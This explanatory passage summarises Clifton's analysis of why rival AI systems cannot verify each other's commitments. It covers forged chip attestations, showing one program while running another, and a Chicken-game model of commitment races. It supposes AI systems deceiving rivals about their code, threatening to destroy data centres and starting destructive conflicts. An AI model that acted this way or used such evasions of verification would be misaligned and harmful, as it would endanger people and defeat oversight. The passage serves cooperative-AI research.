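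Reading a rival's code isn't enough to know what it will do in the physical world. Clifton imagines two robots that read each other's programs and then each press a button. Unless they can check that the program controls the robot's hand, neither can tell from the code which button the other will press. An AI system could show its rival peaceful code while another machine, or a human ally, prepared missiles. It could also run different code from what it had shown. Attestations from its chips about what code they are running wouldn't rule this out, since TEE.fail showed that whoever physically controls the machines can forge such attestations.

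Reading a model's weights wouldn't settle the matter either, because nobody can yet reliably predict a system's behavior from them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) lists how countries could verify each other's claims about AI systems as an open technical problem, and notes that current training methods sometimes fail to produce the intended behavior. Clifton adds that early systems might be able to start a destructive conflict before they can inspect a rival or design a trustworthy successor. They might also be unwilling to spend time on a more transparent design while a competitor gained a lead.

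Being better able to make binding promises can even cause wars. According to *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), committing to a fixed action is easier than committing to one that depends on what others do. A system might therefore rush to commit to a simple threat, such as destroying its rival's data centers unless the rival hands over half its chips. If both systems do this before learning of the other's threat, both may have to carry out their threats. Clifton compares this to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and each hopes the other will swerve. In Clifton's version, a driver scores 1 for winning, −1 for swerving alone and −10 for a crash. In the equilibrium where the drivers choose at random and independently, each refuses to swerve 10% of the time, so they crash in one game out of a hundred.

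Transparency could prevent such a crash by revealing one side's threat before the other makes its own. But it also rewards whoever commits first, since a threat works only if the rival can see it. Clifton suggests a safer kind of commitment, in which each side promises to carry out its threat only if the other rejects a fair division. The two sides would still have to agree on what is fair and find a way to check that neither had missiles that inspecting its code would not reveal.
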